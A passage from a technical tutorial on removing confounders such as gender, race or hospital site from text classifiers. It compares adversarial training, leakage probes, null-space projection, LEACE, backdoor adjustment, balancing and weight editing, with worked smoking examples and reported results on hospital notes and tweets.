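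In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient reversal to a much larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, while fine-tuning it to summarise hospital notes. They trained the adversary to predict the patient's recorded race from the vector for the last token of the input (a token is a word or part of one). The five racial groups were equally common, so chance was 20%. At the checkpoint they selected, a linear probe recovered race from this vector 20.3% of the time and a nonlinear probe 20.6%.

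This is weak evidence that the adversary succeeded where earlier work had failed, because there was little leakage to remove. Without an adversary, the two probes scored only 23.0% and 21.9% at the end of training. The improvement was also temporary. By step 2,000, 800 steps after the selected checkpoint, the probes were back at 22.7% and 22.8%. Making λ up to 25 times as large didn't prevent this, and made the summaries much worse.

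Liu and colleagues then trained probes on the average of all the token vectors from the same model, and these probes recovered race about 27% to 32% of the time. When they attached an adversary to the average instead, the lowest leakage at any checkpoint was still 30.8%. They suggest that the average collects clues from across the note, which makes the clues harder to suppress. An adversary on one vector gives no assurance that the confounder is gone from another, which matters because many text classifiers use an average.

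### How to test for leakage

A sound test follows from these failures:

1. **Use fresh probes.** Freeze the encoder and train new probes on exactly the vector that the label classifier receives. The adversary's own accuracy does not count as evidence.
2. **Hold out people.** Keep all of an author's or patient's texts on the same side of the split between training and test data, as Tan and colleagues' toolkit does. Calculate the uncertainty from the number of people, not the number of texts.
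3. **Balance the data.** Give every combination of label and confounder equal weight, both when training the probe and when testing it. Then test within each class as well.
4. **Vary the architecture.** Train linear and nonlinear probes of several sizes, with several random seeds. Choose the best on validation data and report its accuracy on separate test data, since the highest of many test scores will be too high by luck.
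5. **Include reference points.** Run the same probes on an encoder trained without an adversary, to see how much the adversary removed. Run them with shuffled values of Z too, to check that the procedure gives chance when there is nothing to find.

The smoking example shows why a test within each class is needed. Let h be 1 for smokers and 0 for non-smokers, minus 0.6 if the person is a woman. In the training data, h averages 0.2 for both women and men, so a linear probe trained on everyone would do no better than chance. But among smokers, h is 0.4 for every woman and 1 for every man, so a linear probe could separate them perfectly.

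He and colleagues found a similar case in chest X-rays, where the label was a collapsed lung and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. After they applied LEACE, a probe trained on all the patients predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone did. But among patients with the same diagnosis, probes could still detect the tube.

Probes can reveal leakage but can't rule it out, because a better probe might still find some. A developer should therefore also measure the label classifier's accuracy in each of the four combinations of label and confounder, on people not in the training data.

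## When does the adversary remove the wrong information?

An adversary learns to predict the confounder Z from any feature that helps. When Z is correlated with the label, features that are genuine evidence for the label also help predict Z, so adversarial training may push the encoder to discard them. Elazar and Goldberg warned that removing a protected attribute might also harm the encoder's ability to represent the main task.

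Suppose tweets reveal perfectly who smokes, but reveal gender only through a word that 60% of women and 40% of men use. In the training data of the smoking example, an adversary that predicts "woman" for every smoker is right 80% of the time, while one that relies on the word is right 60% of the time. The adversary can therefore still reach 80% if the encoder drops the word, but only 60% if the encoder drops the smoking evidence and keeps the word. Removing the smoking evidence lowers the adversary's accuracy more than removing the gender word, which is what the encoder should remove.

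The label loss discourages this mistake. Evidence related to Z only through the label can't carry more information about Z than about the label, while a trace of Z related to the label only through Z can't carry more information about the label than about Z. This is why, in the original smoking example, an encoder trained against a perfect adversary keeps the cigarette cue and drops gender when λ is moderate. But real adversaries are far from perfect, and a simple one can lead the encoder to remove the wrong information even when the task looks easy.

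### A gender probe that uses smoking

The main theoretical argument comes from Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. (This Kumar and this Tan are not the ones in earlier sections.) They start from conditions that should favour removal. In terms of the smoking example, they assume that:

1. A frozen encoder stores smoking evidence and traces of gender in separate parts of the representation.
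2. The gender part alone lets a linear classifier identify everyone's gender.
3. Among the people whose gender is hardest to detect, the smoking part also separates women from men.

The third assumption introduces the correlation and concerns only a few people. The classifiers are linear and maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training text. On separable data, cross-entropy training approaches the same solution if it continues long enough.

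Here is a small case with one number for smoking and one for gender. A few people tweet so little that both numbers are weak:

| | Smoking | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Most women who smoke | 3 | 3 |
| Most men who do not smoke | −3 | −3 |
| Women who do not smoke | −3 | 3 |
| Men who smoke | 3 | −3 |
| A few quiet women who smoke | 1 | 1 |
| A few quiet men who do not smoke | −1 | −1 |

All the quiet people belong to the two large groups. That can easily happen by chance, since these groups make up 80% of the training data.

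A probe that uses only the gender number classifies everyone correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that gives gender a weight of 2 and smoking a weight of 1 also classifies everyone correctly, and its margin is (2 + 1)/√5 ≈ 1.34, the largest possible for a linear probe here. The maximum-margin probe therefore uses smoking, even though this doesn't improve its accuracy.

The general proof follows the same idea. It starts with a probe that uses only gender and tilts it slightly towards smoking. The cases closest to the boundary move away from it, because their two features agree. The other cases started further away, so a small enough tilt does not bring them too close.

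### What follows for adversarial removal

The same argument applies to the label classifier. Even if smoking evidence alone predicts the label perfectly, training favours using some gender information, provided that gender also separates the labels among the classifier's hardest cases.

For adversarial removal, Kumar, Tan and Sharma add a trainable linear layer after the frozen encoder and feed its output, h, to a linear label classifier and a linear adversary. The label classifier uses only one direction of h, so the analysis can treat h as a single number. The desired h is the smoking number alone, but an undesired mixture, here (2 × smoking + gender)/√5, raises the label classifier's margin from 1 to 1.34.

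The first part of their two-part theorem shows that the adversary is equally accurate with either version of h. Both versions label every training text correctly, so they have the same sign for each person. The adversary multiplies h by one weight and predicts gender from the sign of the result, so it makes the same predictions with both. In the example, it is right about 80% of the time. But the values of h differ. The desired h is 3 for most women who smoke and for the men who smoke, while the mixture is about 4.0 for those women and 1.3 for those men.

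This part of the example depends on the adversary being so limited. A slightly better one that could also choose a threshold would detect the difference, because it could predict "woman" only when the mixture exceeds 2.7 and be right about 90% of the time.

The second part is that training may still move the encoder toward the mixture after the adversary's objective is subtracted. This requires two further assumptions: the label and Z agree on the label classifier's hardest texts, and gender helps the label classifier on those texts more than it helps the adversary on its own hardest texts. In the example, adding a small amount ε of gender to h raises the label classifier's margin by ε and the adversary's by 3wε, where w is the adversary's weight. The encoder's objective improves if w is below 1/3. A larger w, or a λ well above 1, would reverse the result. The theorem therefore shows only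 that training can move away from a clean encoder.

### What follows for null-space projection

Null-space projection trains a linear probe for Z, deletes the direction that the probe uses, and repeats. Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove separately that if the probe's direction is tilted, deleting it mixes the two kinds of information. In the example, the number that used to depend only on smoking becomes 0.8 × smoking − 0.4 × gender. Most women who smoke now have a value of 1.2, and men who smoke have 3.6. A label classifier that did not depend on gender before now does, even though the classifier itself is unchanged.

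Each projection permanently deletes a dimension, so later projections cannot undo the mixing. The representation keeps shrinking as long as the probe finds a new direction that predicts the confounder, and after enough steps the evidence for the label can disappear too.

One response is to preserve information about the label while removing Z. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, construct a projection that makes the representation's covariance with Z zero while leaving its covariance with the label unchanged. They also prove that if the developer retrains the label layer without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), every projection that deletes the same directions leads to the same predictions. Their projection can therefore help only if the label layer stays frozen or is retrained with such a penalty.

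It also doesn't solve the problem of correlated labels. If we use the smoking and gender numbers above and ignore the quiet people, the only information that remains is smoking − 0.6 × gender. This combination is uncorrelated with gender across the whole training set, but among smokers it is lower for women than for men.

### Experiments on text

Kumar, Tan and Sharma tested both methods without imposing their assumptions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on samples of 10,000 texts from three collections:

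- **Sentence pairs from MultiNLI.** The label was whether the second sentence contradicts the first, and Z was whether it contained a negation word such as "nobody" or "never".
- **Tweets that mention another user or not.** Z was the author's gender.
- **Positive and negative tweets.** Z was the author's race.

A fourth dataset contained 1,000 artificial sentences. The label was whether a sentence included a number word, and Z was the sentence's length. The rate at which the label and Z agreed varied from 50% (no correlation) upwards. In the smoking example, the rate is 80%.

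To measure reliance on Z, they compared a classifier's accuracy on the rare combinations of label and Z with the accuracy of a clean classifier, trained on texts that all had the same value of Z. A score of 0 means the two are equally accurate on those combinations. For the artificial sentences, they could also change the length directly and see how the prediction changed.

On MultiNLI, the adversary reduced this score compared with ordinary training, but left it well above zero at every level of correlation. It did not significantly reduce the score on the two tweet datasets. None of the adversary strengths tested, from 0.00001 to 2, brought the score to zero. On MultiNLI, the adversary's accuracy fell until it was about equal to the rate at which the label and Z agreed. Even successful removal would be expected to leave the accuracy at that level, since the label alone predicts Z that well.

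They also took classifiers trained on data with no correlation and applied adversarial training on correlated data. Reliance on Z increased on both MultiNLI and the artificial sentences. On MultiNLI, this may show only that the adversary failed to stop the classifier from learning the correlation in its new training data, because ordinary training on the same kind of data increased reliance even more. The artificial sentences are better evidence against the adversary. With no wrong labels, both methods scored zero. When 10% or 30% of the labels were wrong, ordinary training still scored zero, but adversarial training did not. Stronger dropout reduced the adversarial classifier's reliance on length.

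Null-space projection did more damage. The experimenters applied it to classifiers that did not use Z, so a correct method would have changed nothing. On MultiNLI, about twenty projections reduced accuracy to the 50% expected from guessing at every level of correlation except zero. On the tweets, accuracy fell below 60%, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

Stopping early did not avoid the problem. With 80% agreement on the artificial sentences, label accuracy first dropped around the seventh projection. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. Retraining the label layer after each projection reduced the damage, but accuracy still fell by more than 20 points in the three reported datasets when agreement exceeded 80%.

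These results support the mechanism better than the theorem's details. The theory predicts that the whole representation will shrink to zero, but it did not. Kumar, Tan and Sharma suggest that RoBERTa also stores information unrelated to Z, which the projections do not remove.

### Would a conditional adversary or balanced data help?

Giving the adversary the label undermines the first part of the theorem. A conditional adversary compares women who smoke with men who smoke. The desired h is about the same for both groups, but the mixture clearly differs between them, so the adversary can now distinguish the two encoders. Smoking evidence also no longer helps predict gender, because everyone in the comparison smokes. In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, linear discriminators trained with the label had decision boundaries quite distinct from each other and from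 that of a discriminator trained without it. An adversary without the label can therefore push the encoder in a direction that is wrong for every class.

The protection is incomplete in a small sample. In the example, all the quiet smokers happen to be women, so weak evidence of smoking still points to a woman. More data would make this kind of coincidence less likely.

Balancing the data undermines the assumptions about the hardest texts, because if the label and Z are uncorrelated, these texts are no more likely to come from one combination of label and Z than another. This fits the experiments, where null-space projection did not destroy label accuracy on MultiNLI at 50% agreement.

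Balancing the groups by repeating or reweighting texts does not change a maximum-margin classifier, because it depends only on where the hardest texts lie. Discarding texts does change it, because this removes most of the quiet people from the large groups. Real networks usually stop training long before they reach the maximum margin, so reweighting can still affect them.

### Controlling for a variable that hardly matters

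Accuracy can also fall when there is nothing worth removing. Landeiro and Culotta found such a case in Yelp reviews, where they used backdoor adjustment rather than an adversary to control for the reviewer's gender and whether the business sold food or drink at the same time. The adjustment improved F1 by up to 20% over ordinary training when the link between business type and sentiment shifted, but made F1 slightly worse when the link between gender and sentiment shifted.

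Their explanation starts from the formula for omitted-variable bias. Suppose that

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z + error

and that z rises by δ₁ for each unit of x. If a linear model leaves out z, its coefficient for x is wrong by β₂δ₁. The bias needs both a link between the confounder and the label (β₂) and a link between the confounder and the text (δ₁). Men and women wrote very similar Yelp reviews, and a classifier could hardly tell them apart, so δ₁ was small. There was little bias to correct, but the adjustment still had a cost. It gave the classifier extra inputs for gender, which correlated with sentiment in the training data without being real evidence, and this led to overfitting.

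The adversary does not always remove the wrong information when there are two confounders. When these were business type and location, the adjustment improved F1 by up to 15% and never reduced it below 98% of its value under ordinary training.

An adversary could do more harm than backdoor adjustment in the gender case. If gender and sentiment were strongly correlated in the training sample, as in the example at the start of this section, sentiment would predict gender better than anything else in the review. The adversary's gradient would then mainly push the classifier to discard evidence for the label.

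Landeiro and Culotta suggest controlling only for variables known to affect the text, or setting the strength of the adjustment according to how well a classifier can predict the variable. Before using an adversary, developers could similarly train a probe to predict Z on data in which the label and Z are balanced. If the probe is barely better than chance, the adversary would bring little benefit.

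### Words that signal both the confounder and the label

So far the label evidence and the confounder have been separate features, at least in principle. Some words are both. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two kinds of misleading feature by asking what would happen if the feature changed:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced.
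- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would produce the label in question.

A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so it is irrelevant and a classifier should ignore it. The word "not" in a sentence pair scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a sentence describing a sum that grows over time, and nobody could determine the label without knowing whether "not" is there. Its sufficiency is low because many sentences with "not" don't contradict the sentence they are paired with.

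Removing a word the classifier needs, such as "not", is the wrong goal, whatever the method. Joshi and colleagues found that removing such features from the representation significantly reduced performance, and that balancing did not make performance equal across texts with and without them. A better adversary would do more harm because it would remove the word more thoroughly. More data can help if it shows the word in many contexts, so that the classifier learns how "not" combines with the rest of the sentence, but then there is no reason to remove it.

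This weakens one of Kumar, Tan and Sharma's experiments. Their Z for MultiNLI was negation, which cannot be separated cleanly from evidence of contradiction, so even successful removal could cause some loss of accuracy. But the correlation probably caused most of the loss, since accuracy did not collapse when they removed negation using uncorrelated data.

Necessary features also make testing harder. Testing whether a classifier relies too much on words shared by two sentences requires pairs that share most of their words although the first sentence does not imply the second. When Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on two sets of such pairs, it classified 93.6% of those from MultiNLI correctly, but only 56.2% of those from HANS, a test set with constructions that are rare in MultiNLI. Low accuracy on a rare combination of label and confounder can therefore result from unfamiliar sentences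 rather than reliance on the confounder.

Hospital notes are an easier case. Suppose that only the Washington staff use a certain abbreviation for injected drugs, while the Boston staff write the words out. The abbreviation then reveals both the label and the source. An encoder could keep the meaning and remove the source by representing the two expressions identically, but it would need enough examples of both to learn that they are equivalent. With too few, it can defeat the adversary more easily by discarding the abbreviation.

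### A second confounder that nobody recorded

An adversary trained to remove gender information leaves age information in place. It may even make the classifier depend more on age, because the classifier can still reduce its label loss by using whatever predictive features remain.

Suppose that in the training data, 75% of younger users and 25% of older users smoke, and age is unrelated to gender among both smokers and non-smokers. Predicting smoking from age alone is right 75% of the time, compared with 70% for predicting it from mentions of cigarettes. Once the encoder has removed gender, the classifier with the fewest training errors predicts from age alone, for the same reason the original classifier predicted from gender.

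The usual checks would not reveal this. The classifier is 75% accurate in all four combinations of gender and smoking, so its worst-group accuracy looks better than that of the cigarette cue. If the link between age and smoking reverses, the classifier's accuracy drops to 25%.

With more data of the same kind, the classifier would still learn that age predicts smoking, and a stronger adversary against gender would not push it to remove age. The developer has to record age, or a proxy for it, and control for it as well as gender.

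### Many values, rare values and continuous values

Recording several confounders soon splits the data into groups that are too small. Ten yes-or-no confounders have 1,024 combinations, or 2,048 with a yes-or-no label, so the 4,405 notes of the Social History Annotation Corpus would average about two per combination of confounders and label. Landeiro and Culotta note that every combination must appear in the training data to estimate how common it is, so the direct method does not suit a large number of confounders. They offer two approximations, which treat the confounders as independent or model them in pairs.

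An adversary also works poorly with a single confounder that has many rare values, such as the clinic a note came from. It cannot learn to recognise a clinic from five notes, so training does little to make the encoder hide that clinic. A conditional adversary also needs notes with both labels from each clinic. If all five notes mention drug abuse, the data cannot be used to separate the clinic's style from the label. More notes from the rare clinics would help, but a larger adversary would mostly memorise the few it had. Merging similar clinics is another option, but the encoder can then keep any differences between clinics in the same group.

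Using one adversary per confounder avoids the huge number of combinations of confounder values, but can miss information about those combinations. Suppose h records only whether someone is either a young woman or an older man. If all four combinations of age and gender are equally common, h contains no information about age alone or gender alone, so neither adversary can predict better than chance. A link between what h records and the label could still mislead the classifier. A joint adversary would detect the information in h, given enough data.

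For a continuous confounder, the adversary can predict a number instead of a category. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* defines its method for both continuous and discrete variables. The adversary's loss then determines what is removed. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of Z given h, so the encoder only has to make that average constant.

Suppose h records which of two groups a user belongs to. Everyone in the first group is 40, while half of the second group are 20 and half are 60. The average age is 40 in both groups, so the adversary cannot do better than predicting 40 for everyone. If smoking is most common at 40, the label classifier can still use the difference between the groups. A better adversary, such as one that predicts the probability of each age band, would help, but more data would not. Narrow bands bring back the problem of rare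 values, and with wide bands the adversary misses age differences within each band.

### When the confounder's effect on the text changes

All these methods learn what traces Z leaves in the training texts. Those traces can change, even if the link between Z and the label does not. Tan and colleagues separate the two for the part of the text, X′, that does not respond to the label:

P(Y|X′) = Σ_z P(Y|z) P(z|X′)

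The first factor is the link that confounding shift changes. The second describes how well Z can be predicted from the text, and a change in it causes a different kind of error.

For example, suppose that only women use the word "makeup" in training, and that 80% of women and 20% of men smoke. Later, half the people who use the word are men. If the smoking rates for women and men have not changed, the rate among users of the word is now 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%, but an ordinary classifier still estimates 80%. An encoder that had removed the word would avoid this error, so adversarial training can help by accident.

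Conditional invariance cannot help when the shift changes the evidence itself. Suppose the Washington hospital introduces a template that puts the line "Drug use:" in every note. A classifier that treated mentions of drug use as evidence in both hospitals may now produce many false positives in Washington. This can happen even if the classifier satisfied conditional invariance perfectly on the old notes, because the guarantee assumes that the distribution of texts for each combination of label and source stays the same.

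More old notes, or a stronger adversary trained on them, would add no information about the new template. The developer needs notes written after the change. If these are labelled, the classifier can be retrained on them. Without labels, an adversary could still compare them with the old notes, as in domain adaptation. But if the rate of drug abuse has also changed, matching the two sets can again remove evidence for the label.

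## How does it compare with balancing, backdoor adjustment and linear erasure?

An adversary acts on the encoder during training. Among the main alternatives, balancing changes the training data, backdoor adjustment changes how the label classifier uses the text, and linear erasure and weight editing alter a model that is already trained. All of these methods need Z recorded for the training texts, but the resulting classifier can label new texts without it. They differ mainly in how much data they lose and in whether the confounder stays in the representation.

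### Balancing the training data

Balancing makes the label equally common for every value of the confounder Z. The simplest method is downsampling, which cuts every combination of label and confounder to the size of the smallest. In the smoking data, with groups of 400, 100, 100 and 400, downsampling keeps 100 users from each group and discards 600 of the 1,000 labelled users.

In the 400 that remain, half of each gender smokes. The gender detector is now right only 50% of the time, while the cigarette cue is still right 70% of the time, so ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on the cue. The main difference from an adversary is that balancing removes the reward for recording gender, whereas an adversary adds a penalty while the label loss still rewards it. Balancing also needs no second network or λ.

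Downsampling discards quickly increasing amounts of data as the label and the confounder become more strongly linked. If the two groups are equally large, and 90% of one and 10% of the other have the positive label, downsampling keeps only 20% of the data. At rates of 99% and 1% it keeps 2%, and if the label and the confounder match perfectly it keeps none.

Developers often don't need to equalise all four combinations. In the Social History Annotation Corpus, the smallest combination is the 371 Boston notes that mention drug abuse, so full downsampling would keep 1,484 of the 4,405 notes. Discarding about 975 of the Boston notes that don't mention drug abuse would also break the link between site and drug abuse, by raising Boston's rate to Washington's 41.1%, and would keep about 3,430 notes.

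The version of balancing that discards fewer users can skew the labels, however. In the smoking data, discarding 375 of the non-smoking men would leave 625 users and a smoking rate of 80% in both genders. A classifier trained on this sample would label everyone a smoker, because even users who never mention cigarettes would have odds of about 1.7 to 1 of smoking. The developer would then have to correct the threshold.

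Upsampling repeats the rarer texts and discards no data, but the copies add no new information, and a large network may memorise them. Both forms of balancing clearly beat both adversaries in the benchmark by Tan and colleagues.

A third option is to create new texts for the rarer combinations. *Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift* (Ding, 2024) combined balancing with this kind of data augmentation. But artificial texts may have a recognisable style. If a developer added them only for women who don't smoke and men who do, a classifier could infer the label from the style and the author's gender together.

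### How backdoor adjustment works

Backdoor adjustment uses all the data. It comes from causal inference, where Judea Pearl developed it to estimate the effect of one variable on another. Landeiro and Culotta adapted it to text classification in 2016, and as far as they knew they were the first to do so. The method has two steps:

1. In training, fit a classifier that receives both the text x and the confounder z, to estimate P(y|x,z).
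2. In use, when z is unknown, compute the prediction for every possible z and average them, weighted by how common each z was in training:

adjusted P(y|x) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z)

In the smoking data, half the users are women, so both weights are 0.5. If the text records only whether someone mentions cigarettes, the probabilities of smoking are:

| | If a woman | If a man | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
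| Mentions cigarettes | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Does not mention them | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

The adjusted classifier labels a user as a smoker only if they mention cigarettes. It is right 70% of the time both in training and after the link reverses.

Real tweets also reveal gender through their words, so in the first step the classifier can learn gender's effect through the weight on z or through the weights of words like "makeup". The averaging in the second step cancels only the part learned through the weight on z.

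Landeiro and Culotta used logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which spreads an effect over all the inputs that could account for it. They added one input for each gender and set the matching one to v and the other to 0. A larger v lets a small weight have a large effect, so the penalty favours assigning the effect of gender to these inputs.

Suppose every woman uses all of 100 particular words and no man uses any of them. For a fixed total effect of gender, the penalty is smallest when the words carry 100/(100 + 2v²) of that effect. At v = 1 this share is 98%, so the adjustment achieves almost nothing. At v = 10 it is 33%.

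Their experiments also indicate that v matters. When they classified Twitter users by city, with gender as the confounder, accuracy under large shifts was low for v below 0.1, rose by about 15 points as v increased, and levelled off from v = 10. At v = 10, the weights of gendered words were close to zero, while the weights of words about the two cities had shrunk only a little.

### Adjustment against downsampling

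On the same Twitter task, downsampling and adjustment with v = 10 were the best methods under large shifts, and both beat ordinary logistic regression by about 20 points. In one setting, adjustment raised accuracy from 60% to 81%. When there was no shift, it lowered accuracy by at most about two points.

One of the weaker methods predicted the label and the confounder jointly and then added up the probabilities for each label. It did up to 30 points worse than the best two. Landeiro and Culotta suspect the training data was too small for the harder task of learning both at once.

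Downsampling did much worse on film reviews, where the label was sentiment and the confounder was whether the film was horror. Only about 5% of the positive reviews were of horror films, so balancing left few reviews to train on, and accuracy was around ten points lower than with the other methods. The shift also harmed ordinary training less, because horror films were a small part of the data.

Landeiro and Culotta compared the methods on Canadian parliamentary speeches, where party and government status match perfectly in the training data. They added examples from the later parliament a few at a time. With only five added, downsampling, which discards data, beat the other methods by 5 to 15 points. Backdoor adjustment overtook it after 58 examples and finished about one point ahead.

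Backdoor adjustment is a good choice for a simple classifier when the dataset is too small to discard texts. Logistic regression with a penalty has a single best solution, so it avoids the instability of training an encoder against an adversary.

Backdoor adjustment is a poor choice for a network that is fine-tuned end to end. It relies on a penalty that is smaller when the model stores the confounder's effect in the input for z, but a trainable encoder can offset this by enlarging its own features. That may be why the method did so badly on drug abuse in Tan and colleagues' toolkit. It also leaves the confounder in the representation, as balancing may, so neither method is enough if the developer plans to share h and must keep Z out of it.

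### Adjustment on hospital notes

Ding and colleagues tested backdoor adjustment on the Social History Annotation Corpus. In their training samples, 50% of the Washington notes and 20% of the Boston notes mentioned drug abuse. They then varied the link between location and drug abuse in the test data, which gave 1,287 combinations of settings, and repeated each experiment five times. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve.

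With a list of the words in each note as input, the adjusted classifier scored between 0.90 and 0.94 across the shifts, while ordinary logistic regression ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. Adjustment made the results steadier, but whether it made them better depended on the direction of the shift:

| Change in the test data | Words as input | Sentence-BERT as input |
|---|---|---|
| More of the drug-abuse notes come from Boston | Adjustment better by 0.02–0.04 | Adjustment better by 0.04–0.06 at the extreme |
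| More of them come from Washington | Ordinary training better by 0.01–0.02 | Ordinary training better by 0.01–0.02 |

Sentence-BERT is a pretrained model that turns a text into a fixed vector, or embedding. The result in the second row is what one would expect, although Ding and colleagues say that it raises questions about the method's scope. Drug abuse was already more common in the Washington notes, so a shift towards Washington *strengthens* the link that the classifier learned. In the smoking example, if the rates moved from 80% and 20% to 90% and 10%, the gender detector's accuracy would rise to 90% and the cigarette cue's would stay at 70%. Any method that removes the confounder, including an adversary, gives up that gain.

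A follow-up paper, *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, measured stability by the slope of a line fitted to performance against log α. A slope of zero means the shift has no effect. With Sentence-BERT embeddings and drug abuse in 20% of the notes, adjustment reduced the slope's size from 0.035 to 0.005, so the fitted loss from a given shift was a seventh as large.

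The same paper tested embeddings from Llama 2, a much larger language model. Even without adjustment, these were more stable than Sentence-BERT's. With drug abuse in 48% of the notes, for example, the slope was 0.024 for Llama 2 and 0.044 for Sentence-BERT. Adjustment improved the Llama 2 results only slightly.

This doesn't show that larger models avoid confounding. With drug abuse in 20% of the notes, the slope was 0.012 for the smallest Llama 2 model and 0.016 for plain word lists, which use no pretraining. After adjustment, neither kind of embedding was more stable than the word lists.

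### Linear erasure

Linear erasure edits the representation after the encoder has finished training. Null-space projection, the older method, can destroy evidence for the label as it deletes one direction after another. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, needs only one step and no trained probe. When Z has two values, it works as follows:

1. Rescale the representation so that all directions have the same variance and are uncorrelated.
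2. Find the direction that separates the average representation of women from that of men, and remove it.
3. Undo the rescaling.

As a formula, with μ the mean of h and Σ its covariance matrix,

h′ = h − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{−1/2} (h − μ)

where P projects onto the direction found in step 2. If Z has C values, the method removes at most C − 1 directions. Of all linear edits that make the groups' averages equal, this one changes the representation least, as measured by average squared distance. Belrose and colleagues introduced the method in *LEACE* (2023), and point out that it needs the labels for Z only to fit the edit, not to apply it to new texts.

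LEACE makes the average representation the same for every value of Z, which rules out linear prediction of Z under any convex loss. This guarantee, which adversarial training lacks, holds exactly on the data used to fit the edit and approximately on new data, but it does not cover nonlinear predictors.

The smoking data shows what that can mean in practice. Suppose h has two numbers, one for mentioning cigarettes (1 or −1) and one for gender (1 for women, −1 for men). In the training data their correlation is 0.24, and the only information left after LEACE is the cigarette number minus 0.24 times the gender number:

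| | Value after LEACE | Share who smoke in training |
|---|---|---|
| Women who don't mention cigarettes | −1.24 | 63% |
| Men who don't mention cigarettes | −0.76 | 10% |
| Women who mention cigarettes | 0.76 | 90% |
| Men who mention cigarettes | 1.24 | 37% |

The average is zero for both genders. A linear label classifier would set its threshold at zero, which amounts to using the cigarette cue. It would be right 70% of the time before and after the reversal. But each of the four kinds of user still has a different value, so a label classifier with a hidden layer could recreate the gender detector by learning to answer "smoker" only for −1.24 and 0.76.

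### The same choice between outright and within-class independence

LEACE does not use the label, so a probe may still detect gender within each class, as with DANN. In the table above, female smokers average 0.16 and male smokers 0.64.

He and colleagues prove that no edit can avoid this when the label and the confounder are linked, unless it removes all linear evidence for the label. The argument is short for the smoking data. Suppose that women and men have the same average representation within each class, m₁ for smokers and m₀ for non-smokers. The overall averages are then:

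- women: 0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀
- men: 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀

The difference is 0.6(m₁ − m₀). LEACE forces it to zero, so m₁ must equal m₀. Smokers and non-smokers would then also have the same average, and no linear classifier could tell them apart.

He et al. therefore propose a conditional version, which removes the differences between groups within each class, much as CDANN's adversary is meant to do. On their chest X-rays, it recovered most of the linear accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE, with little extra leakage within each diagnosis. Balancing the data before fitting LEACE would also remove the conflict, because the factor of 0.6 would become zero.

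### Erasing the source from document embeddings

On text, linear erasure has had its clearest success in search and clustering. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to remove information about source or language from document embeddings, which otherwise cluster by source even when the documents are about the same subject.

One test was to find the German or Italian counterpart of a summary of a Swiss court decision. The largest model tested ranked the right document first 18% of the time before erasure and 83% afterwards. For summaries of US Supreme Court cases from Wikipedia and the legal site Oyez, a smaller model improved from 40% to 75%. Erasure also made clusters of bills, executive orders and newspaper articles match their topics better for all ten models. Performance on unrelated search tasks did not get worse.

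Erasing the source did not help on a collection of news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles each. Adversarial removal has the same problem with rare values.

These improvements did not require removing the confounder completely. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, trained linear and nonlinear probes on similar data. The probes' scores in the table are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column is the share of searches with the right document in the top ten.

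| Documents and confounder | Treatment | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Search success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cases, language | None | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.492 |
| Swiss cases, language | LEACE | 0.577 | 0.923 | 0.969 |
| Swiss cases, language | Main directions removed | 0.600 | 0.817 | 0.882 |
| US cases, source | None | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.626 |
| US cases, source | LEACE | 0.615 | 0.880 | 0.800 |
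| US cases, source | Main directions removed | 0.677 | 0.756 | 0.774 |

After LEACE, a nonlinear probe could still recover the language or source most of the time. The third treatment removes the 22 or 23 directions in which the embeddings vary most, without using any record of Z. The nonlinear probe recovered the language or source less often after this treatment, but search was worse than with LEACE.

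Search can improve despite the leakage because it compares documents by distance, and much of the problem was a constant offset between languages or sources. A classifier trained on labels, however, can learn to use whatever confounder information remains. Kiepura and colleagues did not study what happens when the confounder is correlated with the content, which is the central difficulty in confounding shift. Tan and colleagues' toolkit includes no linear erasure method, so there is no direct comparison of linear erasure with DANN or CDANN on their tasks.

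LEACE is still the natural choice when the developer can't retrain the encoder, for example because a company supplies only the embeddings. It takes a single calculation and has no removal strength to tune. With LEACE, the label classifier should be linear, and a developer who later fine-tunes the encoder would have to fit LEACE again.

### Editing the weights

Another approach is to edit the encoder's weights after fine-tuning. In task arithmetic, the developer fine-tunes two copies of the same pretrained model, one to predict the label and one to predict the source. The difference between the second copy's weights and the original weights represents what the model learned about the source. The developer then subtracts it from the first copy:

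θ_new = θ_label − λ(θ_source − θ_original)

At λ = 0 the label model is unchanged, and a larger λ removes more. Ding developed two methods of this family, TAPER and DAPPER, and tested them with RoBERTa and Llama 2 on hospital notes, hate speech and texts that show distorted thinking. Ding concludes in the thesis that its adjustment methods, which also include backdoor adjustment and augmentation, can make classifiers more robust and improve performance when the shift is extreme.

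Dual Filter also starts from two fine-tuned copies, but sets some weights to zero instead of subtracting. Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, used it to detect dementia from transcripts of speech, with the speaker's gender as the confounder:

1. Fine-tune one copy of BERT to predict dementia and another to predict gender.
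2. In each copy, list the k% of weights that changed most.
3. In the dementia model, set to zero the weights that appear on both lists. Alternatively, zero those that appear only on the gender list, or the whole gender list.

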